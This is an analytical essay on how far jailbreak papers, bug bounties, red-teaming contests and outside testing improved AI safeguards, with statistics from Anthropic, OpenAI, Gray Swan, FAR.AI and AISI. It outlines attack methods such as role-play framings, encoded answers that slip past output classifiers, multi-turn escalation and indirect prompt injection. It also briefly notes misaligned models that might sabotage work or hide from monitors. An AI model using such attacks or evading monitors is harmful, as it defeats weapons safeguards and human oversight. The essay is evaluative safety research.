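Anthropic would probably have built classifiers without academic jailbreak papers. It had promised in 2023 to protect dangerous models, its own researchers had discovered important attacks, and its experiments had shown the limits of refusal training. The idea of using classifiers was also not new, since researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia had all described systems for filtering a chatbot's prompts or answers by the end of 2023. Anthropic employees had also helped write a 2024 paper that tested a classifier on questions about making bombs.

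But a company that relies only on its own staff will miss attacks they don't think of. Published work gave Anthropic techniques from many independent groups, a way to combine those techniques, and public data for measuring false positives. It also helped train the outsiders who attacked the prototypes. Without this work, Anthropic might have built similar classifiers and trusted them too much because its tests were too easy.

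Published research may also have made a practical difference by saving time, even if Anthropic would eventually have built the same system without it. Anthropic described its classifiers in early 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 with a version of them that May. If developing them had taken six months longer, Anthropic would have had to delay the model, release it with weaker protection or find another safeguard. But nobody has shown how much time the research saved, and the trial with novices suggests that a few months without classifiers might have caused little harm in biology at that stage.

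Developers with fewer researchers may benefit more from published defences. Sharma and colleagues published an example constitution, their training methods and a list of practical mistakes to avoid, which another company could use without repeating all of Anthropic's experiments. The paper is not evidence that any other company has done so.

Anthropic would most likely have built some kind of classifier even without published jailbreak research, but later or with less thorough testing. This is a judgement based on the project's history, not a documented fact. If it is right, published research deserves a limited share of the credit, and a typical attack paper deserves very little.

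### What else could researchers have studied?

Researchers who work on jailbreaks have less time for other dangers, such as misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned model might deceive or sabotage a user who has asked for something harmless, whereas a jailbreak happens only when a user seeks forbidden help.

Rando nearly makes this objection. He says that researchers should avoid new jailbreaks by default and think about a bigger problem: "we do not know how to ensure that LLMs behave the way we want". He would prefer them to choose work with a "larger counterfactual impact", meaning work that is less likely to happen without them. But he doesn't claim that jailbreak research specifically held back research on misalignment, or estimate how large any such effect was.

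How much jailbreak research took away from misalignment research depends on what jailbreak researchers would have done instead. A student who tests prompts on a small chatbot might otherwise have worked on an unrelated subject, in which case misalignment research lost nothing. An experienced researcher at an AI company could more easily have switched to misalignment. Without evidence about those choices, any estimate of the loss is a guess.

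People often reply that safeguards against misuse can also help developers monitor their own models. Sharma and colleagues say that a rewritten constitution could cover misalignment, among other dangers, and that the examples generated from it could also train other safeguards, such as probes. In principle, a company could write rules describing sabotage or deception and use them to train a monitor to detect such behavior.

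Misuse safeguards have also benefited from research with wider aims. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Combining Cost-Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety*, a 2025 paper on how to use several monitors when checking everything with the best one would be too expensive. Their probe builds on earlier work on detecting what a model represents internally, including research on finding knowledge in a model without relying on its answers. It is therefore difficult to separate spending on misuse safeguards from spending on this wider research.

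However, neither classifier paper tests whether the systems can detect misalignment. Their training examples concern dangerous weapons, and a classifier that recognises questions about nerve agents might not detect a model quietly weakening a computer program. Anthropic can have experts list forbidden subjects in chemistry, but sabotage might consist of many ordinary actions that are harmful only in combination. A misaligned model might also try to hide its conduct from the monitor, whereas these classifiers were built to catch users who hide their requests.

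The engineering is more likely to carry over than the trained classifiers. The two-stage design, for example, could reduce the compute needed for any kind of monitoring, including the monitoring of training runs. This is a good argument for research on classifiers and probes, but it does little to justify more research on role-play attacks against unguarded chatbots.

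## What did bug bounties and red-teaming contests add?

Critics of jailbreak papers object mainly to attacks on unguarded chatbots. Bug bounties and contests pay outsiders to attack guarded ones, which is closer to the research Rando wants. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own bounties, while the security company Gray Swan runs public contests supported by several developers. These programmes led to some specific fixes, but they also produced impressive numbers that are easy to misread.

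### Anthropic's first bounty

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard system it had not yet released (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). The company received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, professional red teamers and keen newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and triggered the system's classifiers at least three times.

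Anthropic told the participants how the system worked. For most of the two months, it let them revise each report once after learning which answers had enough detail to count. They sent in 113 reports. Nine answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model, but none answered all ten. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

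More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four had one for the hardest. If all ten questions had been easier, one of the same attacks might have been a universal jailbreak, so the result depends partly on Anthropic's choice of questions.

Anthropic then rebuilt the classifiers because the prototype refused far too much to be a usable product. A new version covering the same kinds of weapon had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. It also let through fewer of the bounty attacks when Anthropic replayed them, though that comparison favours the new version because participants had aimed their attacks at the old one. The bounty also exposed the software error that had let flagged text through, which a test of the classifiers alone could have missed.

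### What it means when nobody succeeds

Anthropic describes the result as more than 3,000 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. To see how much this rules out, suppose each of the 183 participants had the same independent chance *q* of finding one. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *q*)^183, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 1.6%. This value is called the 95% upper bound, because any higher *q* would give less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. After *n* failures and no successes, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

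A 1.6% chance of success per attacker matters when many people try. At that rate, a group of 43 people would have an even chance of including someone who succeeds, and a thousand people would produce about 16 successes. If just one of them posts the technique online, others can use it.

Counting hours leads to a similar conclusion. With no successes in 3,000 hours, the upper bound on the rate is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, which is about a month of full-time work for six people. The 3,000 figure is cautious, because Sharma and colleagues' central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

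Both bounds assume that the participants were alike and worked independently, which is unlikely. Participants spent an average of about 26 hours, but the bounds count someone who sent 15 prompts in an afternoon the same as someone who worked for weeks. Skill probably varied even more. If only ten of the 183 were good enough to have a realistic chance, the bounty effectively tested ten people, and the upper bound for each of them is 26%.

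Attempts are also not independent when participants start with the same well-known tricks. If the classifiers block those tricks, nearly everyone fails for the same reason, so their failures are poor evidence of whether an attacker with a new idea would fail.

The payments may also have limited how strong the attacks were. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, which might not attract the best attackers. Participants were paid once an answer had half the detail of an unrestricted model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful technique. But they also learned which answers were good enough, which a novice trying to build a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory.

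### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a newer version of the system, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If the challenge had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could have reported another test in which nobody succeeded.

Sharma and colleagues judged that one of the four participants, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was borderline. It needed substantial changes for some questions and worked on the last one only when the prompt already contained parts of the answer. The other two participants passed all eight questions, but their techniques were not general enough to count as universal. Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight questions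 and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The success rate depends on who counts as a participant. Anthropic counted the 339 people who had passed at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on the challenge. One universal jailbreak among them is a success rate of 0.3%. But 13,960 people tried the system, for more than 10,000 hours in total, which lowers the rate to 0.007%. The smaller group is a better guide to what experienced attackers can do, though it leaves out any who gave up before passing a question.

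A success in the challenge doesn't contradict the null result in the bounty. If each bounty participant had a 1 in 339 chance of succeeding, there would still have been a 58% chance that all 183 failed. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different classifiers and questions.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants could see immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix any weakness it found.

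After the challenge, Anthropic corrected errors in the grader, which had refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and promised to apply what it had learned to later versions of the classifiers. Some of the most successful attacks had encoded the answer to get it past the output classifier. Anthropic later addressed that weakness with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together, but the challenge was only one of several tests that could have prompted the change.

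### Bounties before and after a release

Anthropic's next bounty ran early enough to affect a release. According to Anthropic, participants in the May 2025 programme attacked the planned ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for rewards of up to $25,000. The company found fixes for the jailbreaks discovered through this bounty and other red teaming before it released Claude Opus 4.

This is the clearest documented case of bounty results contributing to a release decision. But Anthropic mentions only "a small number" of these jailbreaks, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many people looked for them and for how long.

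After the release, the bounty became ongoing, and by March 2026 the top reward had risen to $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants get free access to the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers, and try to make it answer a set of harmful questions about biology. The higher reward may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or just that Anthropic values them more.

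Anthropic also uses this programme to test whether its monitoring detects successful attacks. Bounty hunters report their attacks, so the company can check whether it caught them. Ordinary traffic is less useful for this because the company doesn't know how many attacks it has missed.

Government testers probably helped improve the classifiers. Anthropic says that the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, each tested several versions of the classifiers before deployment, on models such as Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The company says their findings helped it strengthen its safeguards.

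### OpenAI's biology bounties

In July 2025, OpenAI invited outsiders to look for biological jailbreaks. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions in a fresh conversation, and $10,000 to the first team that got it to answer all ten using several different prompts. In September, the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept these prizes but required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation.

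The single-prompt rule is stricter than anything a real attacker faces, because someone who needs a different prompt for each question still gets all ten answers. So even if nobody won the top prize, this would not show that attackers couldn't get the information.

OpenAI had released both models before testing began. The bounties could therefore lead to fixes but, unlike Anthropic's May 2025 bounty, couldn't influence the decision to release the models.

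OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required answers to five questions, down from ten in 2025. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of getting each answer has an 11% chance of getting all ten and a 33% chance of getting all five. Unless the new questions are harder, a winning prompt in 2026 might be no more effective than one that failed in 2025.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Its announcements describe the prizes and rules but don't report results. Participants can't publish the results either, because they must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the earlier rounds covered all prompts, answers and findings. OpenAI may have learned a lot from these bounties, but the announcements give no evidence that its safeguards withstood the attacks or that it changed anything afterwards.

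### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan's contests are much larger. In the first, held in September and October 2024, 631 people made 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes, according to Gray Swan. By December 2026 the company had held 19 contests with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models, and had paid out more than $1 million, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests.

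In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 "breaks", or successful attacks. That is 2.8% of messages, but an attack can take several messages, so the share of conversations that ended in a break was probably higher. All the breaks came from 1,179 participants, about a quarter of the total, who averaged 133 each.

A thousand successful breaks on single requests might not include a universal jailbreak, because each could use a different trick that wouldn't get a model to answer all ten questions in Anthropic's bounty.

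A persistent attacker may still break a model that rarely fails. The hardest model to break in November failed on 0.3% of messages. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 messages for an even chance of one break. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages across all the models.

Many of the contests also tested for a different danger than the bounties did. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, sponsored by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out tasks. In one scenario, the attacker tried to get an assistant to reveal another patient's medical records. In another, the attacker tried to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a user identified to it as 14.

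The contest covered 22 models, some of them unreleased, and offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, and they broke every model repeatedly. The paper's reported success rate of 12.7% is the number of successes divided by the number of user sessions rather than attempts.

The most successful attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The user is usually the victim of an indirect attack, so a developer could make its agents ignore hidden instructions without making it harder for a user to get help with a weapon.

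Some of the attacks worked widely. One template succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on one Google model, and in 33% on two models from other companies. The paper calls such attacks universal, but this one would miss FAR.AI's 75% threshold. It also worked across many kinds of misbehaviour rather than unlocking detailed answers in one dangerous field.

### Did developers use the attacks?

A contest improves safeguards only if developers act on the results. The public documents are clearer about who received the attacks than about what the recipients did with them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and the British and American institutes received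 the full set "to support robustness research".

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, among them Rando, co-wrote the paper, so the developers were clearly interested, but this doesn't show that they trained on the attacks they received. Dziemian and colleagues also found that participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so a developer that fixed only the weaknesses exposed by the attacks it received would probably leave many others.

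Evidence on whether these contests affected model releases is also limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, includes Gray Swan's prompt injection contest among its tests. This shows that Reflection thought the contest worth citing when describing its model's safety, but not that a poor result would have delayed the release.

The organiser, Gray Swan, claims more broadly in *Test Safety at Scale* that leading developers use its Arena platform to evaluate models before launching them. The unreleased models in the 2025 contest support this. However, a developer can test a model before launch without letting the result affect the launch. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in making the contests sound important, because it sells security products and its *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform.

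OpenAI gives a much clearer account of training on attacks, but those attacks came from GPT-Red, a model it built to find weaknesses in other models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks and says this made it much more robust to prompt injection. The company says current approaches don't scale, but it still plans to use human and outside red teamers alongside GPT-Red. If automated attackers keep improving, contests may matter less as a source of training data and more as an independent check on whether the training worked.

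### What if someone finds a jailbreak outside a bounty?

Bounties and contests don't necessarily help a researcher who discovers a dangerous jailbreak independently. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that such a researcher often has no safe way to report it. Posting the technique online could help attackers, and testing for dangerous answers may break a developer's rules and expose the researcher to legal trouble.

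In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google directs people to the feedback tools in its products, which let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the jailbreak technique. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across many fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

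They acknowledge that Anthropic and OpenAI offer more, but they say a researcher outside those companies' bounties still has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons. This is too strong in Anthropic's case, because its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), already online in March, has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. Anthropic also welcomes jailbreak reports by email, according to its security policy on the bounty platform HackerOne. The complaint is more convincing for chemical weapons, which the form doesn't cover, and for developers with no comparable form.

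The dispute over secrecy is harder to settle. Anthropic forbids bounty participants from revealing a jailbreak without permission, even after it has fixed the problem. There is a reasonable case for this, because a fix may block one version of a technique but miss similar ones, and the same technique may work on other companies' models. But the rule also keeps participants from telling those companies about weaknesses they need to fix.

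Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret while letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers. This would preserve most of the benefit of secrecy, although even a general description might give a skilled attacker a hint. The current agreements keep many attacks on guarded products out of the scientific literature, and critics of jailbreak papers consider those attacks the most worth studying.

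Another complaint is that developers grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, even though they benefit from claiming that nobody has broken their safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want public criteria and a right of appeal to an independent expert. Eventually, they would like an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, alert every affected developer and set a deadline for publication. They base this proposal on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an early tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center.

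Developers had met some of these demands before the article appeared in August. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties ran all year, and in July Anthropic had opened a less restrictive channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Since the article, developers have put more money into public contests. In October, Gray Swan and several leading developers announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* described a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against working AI agents, which Reflection is sponsoring with other developers. These events give more people a paid and authorised way to attack AI systems, but a three-week contest on prompt injection doesn't help someone who has just found a way to get instructions for a chemical weapon.

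## How hard are today's safeguards to break?

Results from bounties and contests are hard to compare between products because they depend on who takes part. Several outside testers now run the same attacks on many models, and they find that the best-protected models withstand easy, well-known jailbreaks that still work on some competitors. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have still broken every system they have tested, although breaking the strongest ones now takes them hours instead of minutes.

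### The same attacks on four models

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. They assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings, text encodings and fixed follow-up messages. Most came from papers, code repositories and online communities. The team usually rewrote them, because developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. The building blocks combine in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer.

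FAR.AI assembled 360 harmful requests generated by language models, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Its researchers reviewed the requests and revised or replaced unsuitable ones. Half of the final set asked for technical details with little or no legitimate use. Two specialists reviewed each of these, partly to remove requests that would become harmless if reworded. The requests are therefore much more serious than those on AdvBench, the public list that includes a request for a letter of false accusations.

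FAR.AI first tried every combination on a few requests, then ran only the promising ones on the full set. It counted a combination as universal if it passed the 75% threshold in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
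| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert did not need to discover anything new. Across the ten pairings of a domain with one of the two weaker models, random and expert attacks succeeded in much the same places (correlation 0.93). Random search therefore seems to be a good way to find where a model is weak, but it greatly understates how easily a skilled person can exploit the weakness.

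A model's safeguards can also be strong in one domain and weak in another. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. An attacker who wanted help only with cyber attacks could break Grok 4.5 for about $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

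These sums cover the cost of querying the model with a toolkit that FAR.AI had already built. They leave out the labour of building the toolkit and any trouble with suspended accounts. They are most useful for comparing models, whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 100.

### Why FAR.AI calls this a floor

Under the Minimal Standard that FAR.AI built around the test, a model should withstand readily available jailbreaks, and its developer should be able to achieve this with defences that competitors have already described publicly and deployed. A model that fails therefore lacks protection that its developer could have copied. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. A model that passes may still fall to a better attack.

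The main omission in FAR.AI's testing is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the prompt after seeing the model's response. FAR.AI fixed all its prompts in advance, including the follow-ups.

A combination lock shows how much partial feedback can help an attacker. Someone who learns only whether the whole combination is right may need 100,000 tries to open a lock with five dials of ten positions each. If the lock clicks whenever a single dial is right, 50 tries are enough. A refusal reveals much less than a click, but an attacker may still learn something from which wording the safeguards blocked and how far the answer got before it stopped.

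In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI left this and other adaptive attacks out of its July test because they cost much more to run.

The zeros in the table also don't rule out a universal jailbreak. By the rule of thumb applied to Anthropic's bounty, no successes in 1,000 random tries puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.3%. FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 of them could still work, and a patient attacker with the same toolkit might find one. The $14,000 figure is a statistical bound of this kind, so it depends partly on how much testing FAR.AI did.

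Errors by the automated judges may have hidden some successes too. In biology, the judges missed 33% of the answers that people had labelled true jailbreaks. If they missed a third of the harmful answers to every attack, a technique that worked on all the biology requests would score only 67%, and FAR.AI would not count it as universal. The errors can't have been spread that evenly, because the test found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, but the biology counts are probably still too low.

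A model can also get a clean result in this test when someone has already broken it. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, according to CybersecAsia.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened to the public on 1 December 2026, covers more models than FAR.AI and uses a different measure. For 54 models, it estimates the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards and obtains help with a chemical or biological weapon. An attempt can be a single prompt or a conversation. Gray Swan gets attacks for its tests from its public contests and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

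Jailbreak attempts involving chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The success rates against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% for chemical attempts and 6.2% for biological ones.

These success rates are low for a single attempt, but an attacker can try many times. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 76% at a rate of 1.4%, 95% at 2.9% and 99.8% at 6.2%. Halving the rate from 2.9% to about 1.4% therefore reduces the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once by only about a fifth.

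Real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Gray Swan found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. This supports the general point that repeated attempts improve an attacker's chances, but not any particular figure for 100 attempts.

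But at a 1.4% success rate, an attacker would fail about 70 times on average before getting a harmful answer, and the developer's monitoring could detect those attempts.

Gray Swan's scores for other dangers use different units, so the percentages can't be compared directly. In its prompt injection test, attacks compromised the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time "within 15 attacks". If the attacks are independent, that is about 0.16% per attack, compared with Astra's 1.4% per attack for chemical weapons.

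### Attacks that take several messages

An attacker can also approach a forbidden subject gradually over one conversation. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, tested 15 models with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and conversations succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time.

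Single-prompt attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4. In longer conversations, the rates rose to 11.16% for Opus 4.5 and 24.68% for GPT-5.4, so a test that used only single prompts would have missed most of the difference between them. However, all three versions of Amazon's Nova resisted attacks better in conversations than in single prompts.

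A single setting can also affect how easy a model is to jailbreak. When Cisco turned on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, the success rate of jailbreak attempts in conversations fell by 44.83 percentage points. A company that builds a product on this model and turns reasoning off to save money could make it much easier to jailbreak, and customers might not know that the setting had been changed.

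The Next Web reports that Cisco's researchers also got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article adds that success rates "hit 88%", but this is probably the result for the weakest of the 15 models, not a rate for all three chatbots, because it closely matches the top of Cisco's range. The five-turn result is important because it shows that ordinary conversation can get some weapons-related information out of products with strong safeguards. But that information could be anything from a textbook fact to a step in a working protocol, so the result alone doesn't show how much an attacker would gain.

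MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, concentrates on single prompts. In February 2026, it published a method for testing them that starts by sorting attacks into a fixed set of types, so that different testers can repeat one another's work (MLCommons, 2026). Its benchmark measures how much safety a system loses under attack. Testers score the system's answers to plain harmful requests, then attack it and score its answers by the same criteria (MLCommons, *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*).

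Some models answer harmful requests even when nobody disguises them, so a simple success rate mixes this problem with vulnerability to jailbreaks. Measuring how much a model's rate of safe answers falls under attack separates the two, but the size of the drop can mislead on its own. Suppose one system gives safe answers 98% of the time normally and 80% under attack, while another goes from 70% to 65%. The second loses only 5 points compared with 18, but it is less safe in both conditions.

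### Experts need hours instead of minutes

AISI's skilled teams study a system and keep changing their attack until it works, which automated tests mostly don't do. In an early test of four models, basic jailbreaks got harmful answers in 90–100% of cases when the researchers repeated the same attack pattern five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

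The strongest systems have since become much harder to break. In December 2025, Davies reported that AISI needed 10 minutes to break one model and 7 hours to break another released six months later, a 42-fold increase. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar figure, a 40-fold difference in expert effort. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

The 40-fold figure compares two models on certain kinds of malicious request, so it does not mean safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. A model that takes hours to jailbreak for biological misuse may still take only minutes on other subjects.

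Davies attributes the improvement to developers' effort, not to more capable models. In AISI's data, models' scores on capability tests explain only about 10% of the variation in how well they resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI also attributes the strongest safeguards in its test to more than a year of investment in layered defences. If this is right, developers can't expect a model to be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable, and a small company may release a capable model with weak safeguards.

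A newer model's safeguards can be weaker than its predecessor's. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for the two models, where the company says it changed how they handle high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI caught the problem and partly fixed it, but the episode shows that a good result for one model is weak evidence of how well the next will resist jailbreaks.

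A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break can still be a serious obstacle to most people. The novice whom Anthropic worries about would probably need much longer, or might never succeed without copying someone else's technique. For a few experts, the same safeguard can be a minor obstacle, because seven hours is one working day and Anthropic may need days to deploy a repaired classifier. A skilled team that can find another jailbreak in a day could therefore stay ahead of the repairs for some time.

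AISI's more recent results follow the same pattern. CybersecAsia reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours in 2026, and that OpenAI has since built additional detection systems into the next model, GPT-5.6. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 at the end of June and found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because AISI's experts could adjust their attack as they went, while FAR.AI used prompts fixed in advance. OpenAI may also have repaired the weakness between the tests.

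### Is the test of a model or of a product?

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much a result can depend on which safeguards are switched on. Before the release, OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model, some with the full protection of the commercial product and some without its biological classifiers. In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading biosecurity screening. Every version with full protection refused every request, but an early version without the classifiers rarely refused, so the product depended almost entirely on its classifiers to block these requests.

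SecureBio told OpenAI, which then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task even without classifiers. SecureBio first got access on 26 October, and the final report followed on 13 November, four days before the release. Outside testing therefore changed a safeguard before the public could use the model. The update restored a second layer of protection against attackers who get past the classifiers. However, the screening test measures whether the model refuses, so a perfect score does not show how well it would resist a jailbreak.

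Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduces an index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own that applies common jailbreak techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. Models get credit for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on refusals.

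A combined score makes it easier to choose a model for general use, but models with the same score can differ in the share of harmful requests they let through, which matters most for weapons. Suppose the score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 86. A model that refuses 90% and answers 78% also scores 86, although it lets through ten times as many harmful requests.

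Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with whatever safeguards those services include. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without separate classifiers, because an attacker could do the same. The index therefore compares the systems an attacker would face, but it does not show whether a commercial model's resistance comes from its training or from the classifiers around it.

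All these scores can go out of date, because developers can change classifiers without releasing a new model. BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts, measures both whether models refuse hazardous requests and whether they answer harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of the same models between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57% in early November.

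### One jailbreak, several results

Assessments of the same jailbreak can differ without any of them being wrong. Suppose a jailbreak works on 60% of requests about chemical weapons and on nothing else. FAR.AI would not count it as universal, because 60% is below its threshold. In a study of success rates, it would score 60% for chemistry, or 12% if the result were averaged across five domains of equal size. An AISI expert might spend another few hours improving the technique until it worked on nearly everything, and would then report that the system's safeguards had been broken. If the answers contained only facts from textbooks, the jailbreak would still give an attacker almost no uplift.

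The differences between the tests matter most when someone uses one test to dismiss another. FAR.AI did not test what an expert can do by adapting an attack to one model, so its result is consistent with the claim that experts can break every model. Safeguards can still be useful given AISI's result, because a system that takes a specialist seven hours to break may stop nearly everyone else.

Testers also lack a common way to say how bad a successful jailbreak is. When it described its safeguards for Fable 5, Anthropic noted that no agreed framework for severity existed and asked others to help create one. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft for cyber attacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that it scores each jailbreak from zero to three on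 four questions:

- How much does it let an attacker do beyond what other models and tools already allow?
- How many kinds of attack does it unlock?
- How easy is it to use?
- How easy is it to discover?

The answer to the first question limits how much the other answers can change the final rating. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic scores zero on that question if the attacker could buy the same service on the black market. A jailbreak that gives an attacker roughly the abilities of a model without safeguards scores three. A new way to get trivial help would therefore get a low rating however often it worked, which addresses the critics' main complaint.

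The score also depends on what other models can do, so the same jailbreak will be rated less serious as unprotected models improve, even if it gives the attacker the same answers. The forum was taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime. The draft covers only cyber attacks. Biology has no equivalent common scale, although developers have relied on resistance to universal jailbreaks more there than in any other field.

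### The testers' ties to developers

Most of these testers are independent in that they don't build the leading models, but many work with the companies that do. Gray Swan (2026) sells private evaluations to AI developers and built 12 of its tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which also makes AI models. It says it pays for its public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. The partnership evidently did not keep a poor result for Nvidia out of the tracker, since one of the company's models came last in the prompt injection test, with a rate of 94.3%.

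FAR.AI, which calls itself an independent nonprofit, had attacked versions of Anthropic's second-generation classifiers before the ranking in which Anthropic did well. That earlier work may have helped Anthropic prepare for the kind of attack FAR.AI uses. If so, the product really improved, but the test was also easier for Anthropic than for a company FAR.AI had never worked with. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well, though, so familiarity with FAR.AI can't fully explain Anthropic's result unless OpenAI had it too.

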